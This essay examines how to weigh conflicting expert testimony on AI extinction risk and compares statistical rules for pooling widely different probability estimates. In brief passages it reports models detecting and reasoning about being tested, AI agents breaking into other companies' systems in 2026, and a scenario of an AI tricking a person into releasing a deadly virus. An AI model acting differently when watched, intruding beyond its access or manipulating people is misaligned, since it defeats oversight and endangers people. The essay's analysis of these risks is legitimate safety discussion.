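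Suppose someone in his position would deny the danger 95 percent of the time if it were negligible and 90 percent of the time if it were substantial. A listener who starts with a 50 percent chance that the danger is substantial should lower it only to 49 percent after hearing the denial. If he warned of danger instead, which he would do 5 percent of the time in the first case and 10 percent in the second, she should raise it to 67 percent. Testimony against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence because people rarely give it unless they believe it.

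But sincere people can still be wrong. Someone who gives away his savings because he expects the world to end on Friday clearly believes it, but his sincerity is very little evidence that it will happen.

To apply the principle, a listener has to know which answer serves the speaker, and for AI developers this is unclear. Reassurance may keep customers happy and regulators away, but a company that warns that its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Two leading sceptics disagree about which effect is larger. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and co-founded Coursera, thinks fear has been "great PR" and has helped to convince investors, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). In Forlini's interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun calls the same warnings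 "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If Ng is right, developers' warnings help their business and should count for less, but if LeCun is right, the warnings hurt their business and a listener should take them more seriously than LeCun does.

Safety researchers have interests as well, since their grants, jobs and standing depend partly on other people believing in the danger. Many of them could probably earn as much by building AI systems, so money doesn't explain well why they chose the work. It could still make them slow to conclude that the work is unnecessary.

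### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, made the clearest financial sacrifice. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising for Anthropic. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, the other company he accused of gambling with people's lives, so his warning could have lowered or raised the value of his own investment, depending on whether alarm hurts or helps AI companies. The post also brought him an audience, with more than 150 million views in two days, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

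Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies compromise it later. He also reported that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it, which he said was a daily fact of the work. A listener can use that observation without accepting his forecast.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. As the head of a safety team, Hubinger gains if people think safety is an urgent problem, but he also gains if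 they think his team is solving it, and he said it wasn't clearly doing so. He risked annoying his employer, though perhaps not by much, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, as IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports.

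On the BBC's Newsnight that week, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times. The remarks are compatible, but they give little support to 10 percent in particular. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, 3 percent or 30 percent may not be unreasonable either. Hinton's earlier figure was 10 to 20 percent over three decades, but a steady 10 percent per decade would compound to 27 percent. He may expect the first decade to be the most dangerous, or he may have become more worried. More likely the numbers are rough, since he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. Hinton left Google in 2023, so he has no employer to promote, and a scientist is unlikely to want to be remembered for helping to create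 something that could kill everyone.

Paul Christiano, who earlier defended the AI Impacts survey against lilly's criticism, said as he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and he said most people could then die. He gave no probability, so "meaningful" could mean 2 percent or 40 percent.

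Christiano was criticising an organisation whose board he had just joined, which was mildly against his interest. But a member of a safety committee also matters more when people think safety is urgent. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

### How much one resignation shows

Few people resign over the danger from AI, and those who do are unusually convinced of it. Coxon was one of the first Anthropic employees to leave over safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. In a large enough industry, somebody will probably resign over it whether or not the danger is real.

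Suppose that AI companies employ 3,000 researchers, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of resigning publicly if the risk is negligible and a 0.3 percent chance if it is substantial. The chance that at least one resigns is then 95 percent if the risk is negligible and over 99.9 percent if it is substantial. A listener who gave substantial risk a probability of 50 percent should therefore raise it to only 51 percent on hearing that somebody has resigned, even though each researcher is three times as likely to resign if the risk is substantial. The number of resignations would be much more informative, because she should expect about three if the risk is negligible and nine if it is substantial.

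It is hard to tell what people who stay at AI companies think of the risk. They may be unconcerned, they may need the salary, or they may think they can do more good from inside. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in which, according to CBS News, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Signing a letter is easier than resigning, so it attracts people with weaker convictions. But the signatories asked for tools and didn't give a probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could have signed.

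Researchers who think AI is safe have no way to prove they mean it that compares to resigning in protest. A listener who gives weight only to statements that involve a personal sacrifice will therefore hear mostly from people who are worried.

### What Khlaaf and Xing replied

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that people need to be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. She was speaking to a CNN reporter whose article Scripps News published. Her institute criticizes the AI industry, so commercial interest doesn't easily explain her doubts.

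If people are still alive in 2036, that will refute a flat prediction that AI will kill everyone by then, but not Hubinger's estimate, because someone who puts the risk at a little over 10 percent expects humanity to survive. Khlaaf's objection is stronger against accounts of how the disaster would happen. Nate Soares argued in the same article that an AI able to improve itself would find methods beyond human imagination. If so, no particular obstacle could count against his conclusion. His case then depends on whether such an AI will exist and what it will try to do, and researchers can gather evidence about both.

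In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) offers a standard for the first of these. He accepts that AI systems have improved parts of the machinery by which they learn, but distinguishes this from a process that keeps improving itself without human intervention, using only computing resources, power and data. Evidence of such a process would support Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano, who all fear it, while continued dependence on human ideas would support Klainerman.

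Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told CNN that a much more intelligent system could conceivably trick a human into building and releasing a deadly virus. In the same article, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, compared making a lethal virus to building with Lego without instructions, because the steps have to happen in the right order and at the right temperature, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. He also said that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but the weapons remain rare because laws and police control the supply chains.

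Xing holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, so he knows more about this step than most of the AI researchers who disagree about it. His argument is good evidence that a biological attack would be difficult, but weaker evidence that a highly capable AI would fail, because the controls he describes have only had to stop people.

Khlaaf made a similar point about nuclear facilities, which operators keep disconnected from the public internet. She noted that someone had to bring Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, inside on a USB drive. This shows that isolation makes an attack harder, but also that an attacker can overcome it with the kind of human help that Larsen's scenario relies on.

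### LeCun and Ng since the warnings

On 1 October 2026, Forlini reported that LeCun wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about that year's incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. He blamed badly designed test environments and called the incidents "totally preventable". But preventable accidents can still happen, and LeCun himself said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, more accidents are likely until the labs gain that understanding.

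LeCun attributed the warnings mainly to ideology. He said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism in particular. He has interests of his own, because he founded the AI company AMI Labs. El Destape's *Está delirando*, an Argentine report on the interview, says he worried more that large companies would shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors, and AMI Labs is one of those competitors. These interests don't make him wrong, but they mean his denial is not testimony against interest.

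On 17 September, Ng called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). The following month, in a speech that NDTV Profit reported, he compared AI to aviation. He said engineers can't control aeroplanes perfectly but have made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. The comparison holds only for failures that people survive and can study, so Ng's argument depends on smaller failures happening before any loss of control that people wouldn't survive, and revealing what would cause it. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that smaller failures do come first.

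Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. An estimate that low gives almost no weight to the possibility that his opponents are right, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true figure is 10 percent would raise his estimate to about one in 10,000. He founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to use AI, so he also has something to gain if people are calm about the technology, though a teacher with no business interests could hold the same view.

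### Can anyone test a story about motives?

Ng attributes the warnings to companies' desire for publicity, investors and regulation that shuts out rivals. The investor Steve Eisman suspects that AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis" that will lead to regulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Someone on the other side can equally say that Huang, LeCun and Ng deny the danger because regulation would cost them money. With small changes, people could use the same arguments to discredit climate scientists or oil companies. If a listener can find a selfish motive for whatever an expert says, she can't use that motive to judge whether the expert is right.

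Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability therefore applies to claims about motives too. Such a claim is testable if it predicts a difference between people who have the motive and similar people who don't. If commercial interests made researchers exaggerate the risk, those in industry should give higher estimates than those in academia, and they should give lower estimates if those interests made them play it down. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, both groups had a median of at least 5 percent. This counts against the idea that commercial interests explain all the concern, though people rounding their answers to 5 could hide a modest difference.

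Researchers could also ask the same people about the risk before and after their shares vest, or before and after they leave a company. If the warnings are marketing, people should sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon says they sound more worried in private, but he is only one witness. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. Senior employees may know more, but they may also own more shares or have been more worried when they joined, so this pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

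IBTimes Australia reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested some of the warnings about AI could be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. If the share sales were the main reason, the warnings should have begun as the sales approached and should fade afterwards. But Klainerman notes that the heads of both companies signed a statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The share sales can't explain that statement, although both companies already had a reason to impress investors.

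### Does a change of mind count for more?

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who spent their careers developing the methods behind modern AI, also signed the 2023 statement. Both had become much more worried that year. Bengio has since explained that people in the field expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might now take only a few years. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, stayed calm.

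An expert who changes their mind shows that their view can respond to events, which a listener can't assume of an expert who has always said the same thing. Hinton and Bengio also had to accept that their life's work might be dangerous, which few people would find convenient. But a listener who counts the experts who changed their minds must also count those who saw the same events and didn't.

Suppose that 20 percent of calm experts would have become alarmed by now if the danger were substantial, and 10 percent if it were negligible. A change of mind is then twice as likely if the danger is substantial. An expert who stays calm is slight evidence of safety, because 90 percent would stay calm if the danger were negligible and 80 percent if it were substantial. If the three prizewinners judged independently, a listener who started at 50 percent would move to 78 percent. But Hinton and Bengio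 are long-standing colleagues who reacted to the same advances. If their changes of mind count as one piece of evidence, the listener should move only to 64 percent.

Bengio's reason for changing his view matters more than the fact that he changed it. He was moved mainly by how fast AI was progressing, so a listener who has already taken that progress into account shouldn't raise her estimate of the risk again because Bengio noticed it too. His change is also little evidence about whether machines that surpass people would be dangerous, which is a large part of his disagreement with LeCun.

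Experts who now seem immovable may have changed their minds earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky originally believed that advanced AI would be friendly, according to the Los Angeles Times. Christiano's statement was only partly a change of mind. Chivers (2026) points out in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that recent progress had made Christiano see the danger as close, but he had co-written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016.

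An unchanged view can also be well founded. In his letter *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), Ng wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but felt obliged to keep an open mind because he respected some of the people who disagreed. He promised to speak to some of them and report back. If he did and found specific mistakes in their arguments, his continued confidence is stronger evidence than that of someone who never asked, though a listener would need to hear what the mistakes were.

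### Did funders shape the AI Impacts survey?

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts designed its survey to please funders who worry about AI. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to distort the results. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce the same bias to please funders.

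Grace's first point is weak. Funding may be easy to find because funders like the results, and researchers can please a funder without intending to, for instance by their choice of questions. The payments are better evidence that the group wasn't seeking alarming answers, because it could have saved money by relying on enthusiastic volunteers if it were. But she concedes that paying respondents would also make sense for a group that only wanted to look unbiased.

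The survey offers evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. AI Impacts asked half the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. It also points out that its respondents contradict themselves when the wording changes, which makes its own headline figures look less reliable. A group that wanted to please funders worried about AI would have had a reason to leave that out. A more direct test would be for researchers with different funders to ask the same population the same questions.

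## How should widely different probabilities be combined?

A listener may allow for every expert's interests and still have estimates of the risk that differ a hundredfold. If she wants a single number to act on, she needs a pooling rule, which is a stated way of combining several probabilities into one. Three rules are common:

- The median is the middle estimate when all the estimates are in order.
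- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p). It is the nth root of the product of the odds, (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), which she turns back into a probability with p = o / (1 + o).

Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, so statisticians also call it logarithmic pooling.

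The choice of rule often makes little difference. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes a hypothetical meteorologist who advises the governor of Florida on hurricane preparations and whose three models give probabilities of 10, 25 and 70 percent. The median is 25 percent, the geometric mean of odds gives 31 percent and the arithmetic mean is 35 percent. The governor would probably make the same preparations in each case.

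### A panel on which the rules disagree

Suppose that nine experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and two put it at 50 percent. Then suppose that the nine become more confident and lower their estimates by a factor of a hundred, to 0.001 percent, while the other two don't change theirs.

| Pooling rule | Nine experts at 0.1% | Nine experts at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.001% |
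| Geometric mean of odds | 0.35% | 0.008% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.2% | 9.1% |

With the original estimates, the arithmetic mean is 26 times the geometric figure. When the nine become more confident, the median falls a hundredfold and the geometric figure falls about 43-fold, but the arithmetic mean barely moves because almost all of it comes from the two worried experts. Their estimates contribute 9.1 percentage points, and the mean would not fall below that even if the other nine all said "one in a trillion". Whether extra confidence in a "no" is informative therefore depends on the rule used to combine the estimates.

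The same is true of extra confidence in doom. If the nine stay at 0.1 percent and the two worried experts go from 50 to 99 percent, the arithmetic mean rises to 18.1 percent and the geometric figure to 0.8 percent. If the two then go to 99.9999 percent, the arithmetic mean rises only to 18.3 percent, but the geometric figure rises fivefold, to about 4 percent. The median stays at 0.1 percent throughout.

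The geometric rule fails when experts are certain. If one expert on a panel of eleven answers exactly zero, as some superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, the pooled figure is zero whatever the other ten believe. If another answers 100 percent, the formula has no result. Anyone who uses the rule has to replace such answers with less extreme ones. On this panel, replacing a single zero with one in a million gives pooled odds 3.5 times as high as replacing it with one in a trillion.

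### What each rule assumes

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which each of several rules gives exactly the right probability. The arithmetic mean is right when only one of the estimates applies and nobody knows which. In the paper's example, the answer to a question about "Cambridge" has a 30 percent chance of being yes if the asker means the English city and an 80 percent chance if the asker means the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the chance of a yes is 55 percent.

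When two forecasters both started from 50 percent and have independent evidence about the same case, multiplying their odds is correct. Two forecasts of 80 percent then combine to 94 percent. If those forecasters also exaggerate, so that someone whose evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1, the geometric mean of their reported odds is correct.

Using the wrong rule can be expensive. In one of the simulations by Tammet and colleagues, two forecasters had independent evidence. After 100 even-money bets, a gambler who multiplied their odds would have had about 478 times as much money as one who averaged their probabilities. In the simulation in which only one of the two estimates applied, the gambler who averaged made money and the one who multiplied lost money.

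Experts on AI risk don't clearly fit either description. Their disagreement looks partly like the Cambridge case, because one camp may have roughly the right picture of advanced AI while the other camp's probabilities may be worthless. But both camps have some evidence, and a listener who knew all of it could do better than picking a camp at random.

### The case for the arithmetic mean

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean as a quick rule for people who don't know which expert to trust. The mean protects them against a single unreliable source because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so one expert on a panel of eleven can move it by at most about 9 percentage points. The logarithm of the odds has no such limits, so one careless estimate of "one in a trillion" can greatly lower the geometric mean of the odds.

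The essay also points out that geometric pooling can give inconsistent answers about mutually exclusive events. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction through misuse of AI at 9 percent and through loss of control at 1 percent, and another expert says the reverse. Both think the total is 10 percent. The geometric rule gives about 3 percent for each cause, or 6 percent in total, but 10 percent if the listener asks only about the total. The arithmetic mean gives 5 percent for each cause, and the total is 10 percent however the listener divides the question.

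A commenter on the essay replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment. The geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million, which is much more sensible.

Another commenter used the same numbers in an example where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance that, within a year, someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine see a long sequence, assume that a match would be an extraordinary coincidence, and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so she says 1 in 10. The listener should ignore the nine. No rule that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both cases, so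 a listener to the AI panel needs to know whether the two worried experts resemble the confused lottery player or the woman who looked up the sequence.

### The case for the geometric mean and the median

According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the main attraction of logarithmic pooling is that it gives substantial weight to experts' low probabilities. An expert who has good grounds for saying 0.001 percent knows much more than one who can only justify 0.1 percent, but the arithmetic mean barely reflects this difference.

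A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested this idea with a simulation in which experts looked at the same developing evidence at different times. Experts who looked later knew more and, on average, gave more extreme forecasts. Averaging the log odds therefore beat averaging the probabilities. The commenter added that on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, the median and the average of log odds had both consistently beaten the average of the probabilities.

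Part of this success may come from correcting a crowd's caution. When all the estimates are on the same side of 50 percent, the geometric rule always gives a figure at least as far from 50 percent as the arithmetic mean is. That improves accuracy if the arithmetic mean is too close to 50 percent, but reduces it if the experts are overconfident, as the political experts in Tetlock's study were.

The median limits the effect of answers that are far too high or too low, so it suits large surveys where a few respondents misread the question or type the wrong number. But it can also give no weight to a large minority's view, then jump to that view when one expert switches sides. If six experts say 0.1 percent and five say 50 percent, the median is 0.1 percent. If one of the six switches to 50 percent, the median becomes 50 percent, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 23 to 27 percent.

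### What extremizing does

Forecasters sometimes extremize a combined probability, meaning they push it further from 50 percent, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. They do this because forecasts based on different evidence reinforce one another. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of differing forecasts doesn't pool the forecasters' information, and so needs this kind of correction.

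*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for a particular model of what forecasters know, that a small push away from 50 percent is more likely to help than to hurt, but finds that it doesn't always help. On the invented AI panel, a power of 1.5 would reduce the geometric figure from 0.35 percent to about 0.02 percent, so a listener needs a good reason to push that far.

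The listener also needs to know whether to raise or lower the pooled forecast. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure how extreme a forecast is from the base rate (how often the event usually happens) instead of from 50 percent. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10 percent of days, so a forecast of 40 percent is more extreme than one of 30 percent. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30 percent. Each has found a reason to expect more rain than usual, and together their evidence justifies 62 percent. If the listener measures from 50 percent and squares the pooled odds, she lowers the forecast to 16 percent when she should raise it.

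Nobody knows the base rate for extinction caused by a new kind of machine, and the result of combining experts' estimates depends on the rate they started from. If two experts with independent evidence both started at 50 percent and ended at 0.1 percent, their combined evidence would bring the chance down to one in a million. If they had started at 0.01 percent and ended at the same 0.1 percent, the combined figure would be about 1 percent, or 10,000 times higher.

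Shared information is a reason to extremize less, and Lichtendahl and colleagues find that it can even make the right forecast less extreme than the average. Experts on AI risk share much of their evidence, so it is hard to justify extremizing their estimates in either direction.

### Why success on ordinary questions may not carry over

Most questions that researchers can score are about fairly common events, for which the rules give similar results. For estimates of 20 and 60 percent, the arithmetic mean is 40 percent and the geometric rule gives 38 percent. Scores on many such questions can show that one rule is slightly better on average, but they are little help in choosing a rule when estimates differ by a factor of 500 or more.

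Counting correct yes-or-no predictions would be even less informative. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two forecasts, averaging the probabilities, taking the geometric mean of the odds and multiplying the odds all give a pooled forecast on the same side of 50 percent. The three rules would therefore score equally well.

Very small probabilities are also extremely hard to check. Suppose experts give a probability of 0.001 percent to each of a thousand unrelated events whose true probability is 0.1 percent. They have understated every risk a hundredfold, but there is still a 37 percent chance that none of the events will happen and their record will look perfect. We have no such series of trials for extinction. The geometric mean's good results on scored questions therefore support using it for ordinary forecasts, but are only weak evidence that it gives the right weight to an expert's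 very low probability of extinction from AI.

### Weighting experts by past accuracy

A listener could give more weight to experts with better records. In a method that Roger Cooke published in 1991, the organisers include test questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. Experts answer with ranges, and they get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they claim and are narrow enough to be useful. An expert who does badly may get no weight.

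For AI risk, the test questions would have to require the same skill as judging whether humanity will survive. Nobody has shown that any available questions do, and participants' accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to how worried they were about the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise finds no empirical basis for deciding how to weight AI researchers against superforecasters.

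Weights would also matter less than the choice of rule on a panel as divided as the invented one. Tripling the weight of each of the two worried experts raises the arithmetic mean from 9 to 20 percent, while tripling the weight of each of the nine calm experts instead lowers it to 3.5 percent. Even 3.5 percent is ten times what the unweighted geometric rule gives.

Track records are more useful for parts of the problem, such as how fast AI will improve or how hard it is to make a dangerous virus. The listener would still have to combine these answers into an estimate of overall risk, but at least some of the weights would be based on relevant evidence.

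### How low does the probability have to be?

People usually want a probability so they can decide what to do. In the simplest model, a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss of L. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than C / L. Tammet and colleagues apply this rule to a computer's answers, which a person should check whenever the probability of an error exceeds the cost of checking divided by the cost of letting an error through.

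Suppose that a precaution against an AI catastrophe costs $100 billion and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 percent. With the original panel, the arithmetic mean of 9.2 percent gives an expected loss of about $920 billion, so the precaution is well worth it. The geometric figure of 0.35 percent gives an expected loss of $35 billion, and the median gives $10 billion, so the precaution is too expensive under either rule. Whether to act therefore depends on the pooling rule, since the experts' estimates are the same in all three cases.

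If the loss were $1,000 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.01 percent, and all three rules would favour the precaution. The nine calm experts' extra confidence would then matter, because lowering their estimates to 0.001 percent would bring the median and the geometric mean below the threshold. The arithmetic mean would remain far above it.

To justify ignoring a risk, a person therefore has to show that its probability is below the threshold, not just that the catastrophe probably won't happen. If the threshold is 1 percent, an expert who says "extremely unlikely" and means 2 percent has given a reason to act.

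The threshold is higher for measures that cost more or are less effective. If the $100 billion precaution removed only a tenth of the risk of the $10 trillion catastrophe, the threshold would rise from 1 to 10 percent, and the precaution would not be worth paying for under any of the three rules. A measure that cost $50 trillion and fully prevented the $1,000 trillion loss would have a threshold of 5 percent. So the same estimate can justify testing AI systems carefully without justifying a ban on building them.

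Choosing a policy requires more than an estimate of the total risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a government can know an event has a 20 percent chance and still know little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. It recommends asking forecasters how their estimates would differ under different policies. A panel that did this could estimate how much of the risk each policy would remove.

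For a decision like this, one argument for the arithmetic mean doesn't depend on forecasting scores. If the listener thinks that one of the eleven experts is right but has no idea which, she might give each an equal chance. Her expected loss is then the average of the losses that the eleven estimates imply, which is the same as the loss implied by their arithmetic mean. But she needn't weight the experts equally. If she gives the nine calm experts a combined chance of 99 percent and the two worried ones 1 percent, the probability falls from 9.2 to 0.6 percent. To defend that choice, she needs reasons for trusting the nine so much more than the two.

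### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* objects that if the possible loss is large enough, C / L becomes so small that almost any precaution seems worthwhile. It adds that precautions have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Regulation may favour large companies over small ones, hinder open-source developers, and discourage research whose benefits nobody can count.

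The objection is right about infinite losses. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any finite expense, so the calculation can't help anyone choose between policies. The same reasoning would support every other precaution against extinction, including some that conflict. When the probability is as small as one in a trillion, a listener also can't be confident that a precaution won't slightly increase the danger.

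But the calculation works with finite losses, and it can favor doing nothing. Suppose we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now. A 0.35 percent chance that all of them die amounts to 28 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of effort. Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million over a century amounts to 800 expected deaths. Road accidents kill more than a thousand times as many people every year, so someone who accepts Ng's figure can reasonably spend money on safer roads instead. The argument for acting on AI risk depends on a probability well above Ng's, which has to be supported with evidence.

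### Should anyone combine guesses at all?

A more basic objection is that these estimates have no tested model behind them, so combining them only makes guesswork look precise. If people guess how many coins are in a sealed box that none of them has seen inside, averaging their guesses adds no information about what it contains. Geoffrey Hinton has called such probabilities wild guesses, although he gives them himself.

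This is a good reason not to report either 9.2 percent or 0.35 percent as the risk, but it isn't a reason to ignore the risk, because declining a precaution also depends on a judgement about probability. Suppose a fully effective precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1 percent. A government that rejects it because the danger seems too small is assuming that the risk is below 0.1 percent, even if nobody writes the number down. If the figure is only a guess, the government has as little support for assuming a low one as a high one.

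Some decisions can be made without a precise probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares AI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners prepare for plausible, very damaging attacks without first agreeing on how probable they are. For AI, the same approach would mean choosing measures that are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as employing people who can test AI systems.

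The listener can also pool the estimates by all three rules and compare each result with the threshold for her decision. If all three results fall on the same side, she can act without deciding which rule is best. If they don't, her decision depends on whether she trusts the nine confident experts or the two alarmed ones, and she has to go back to their reasons.
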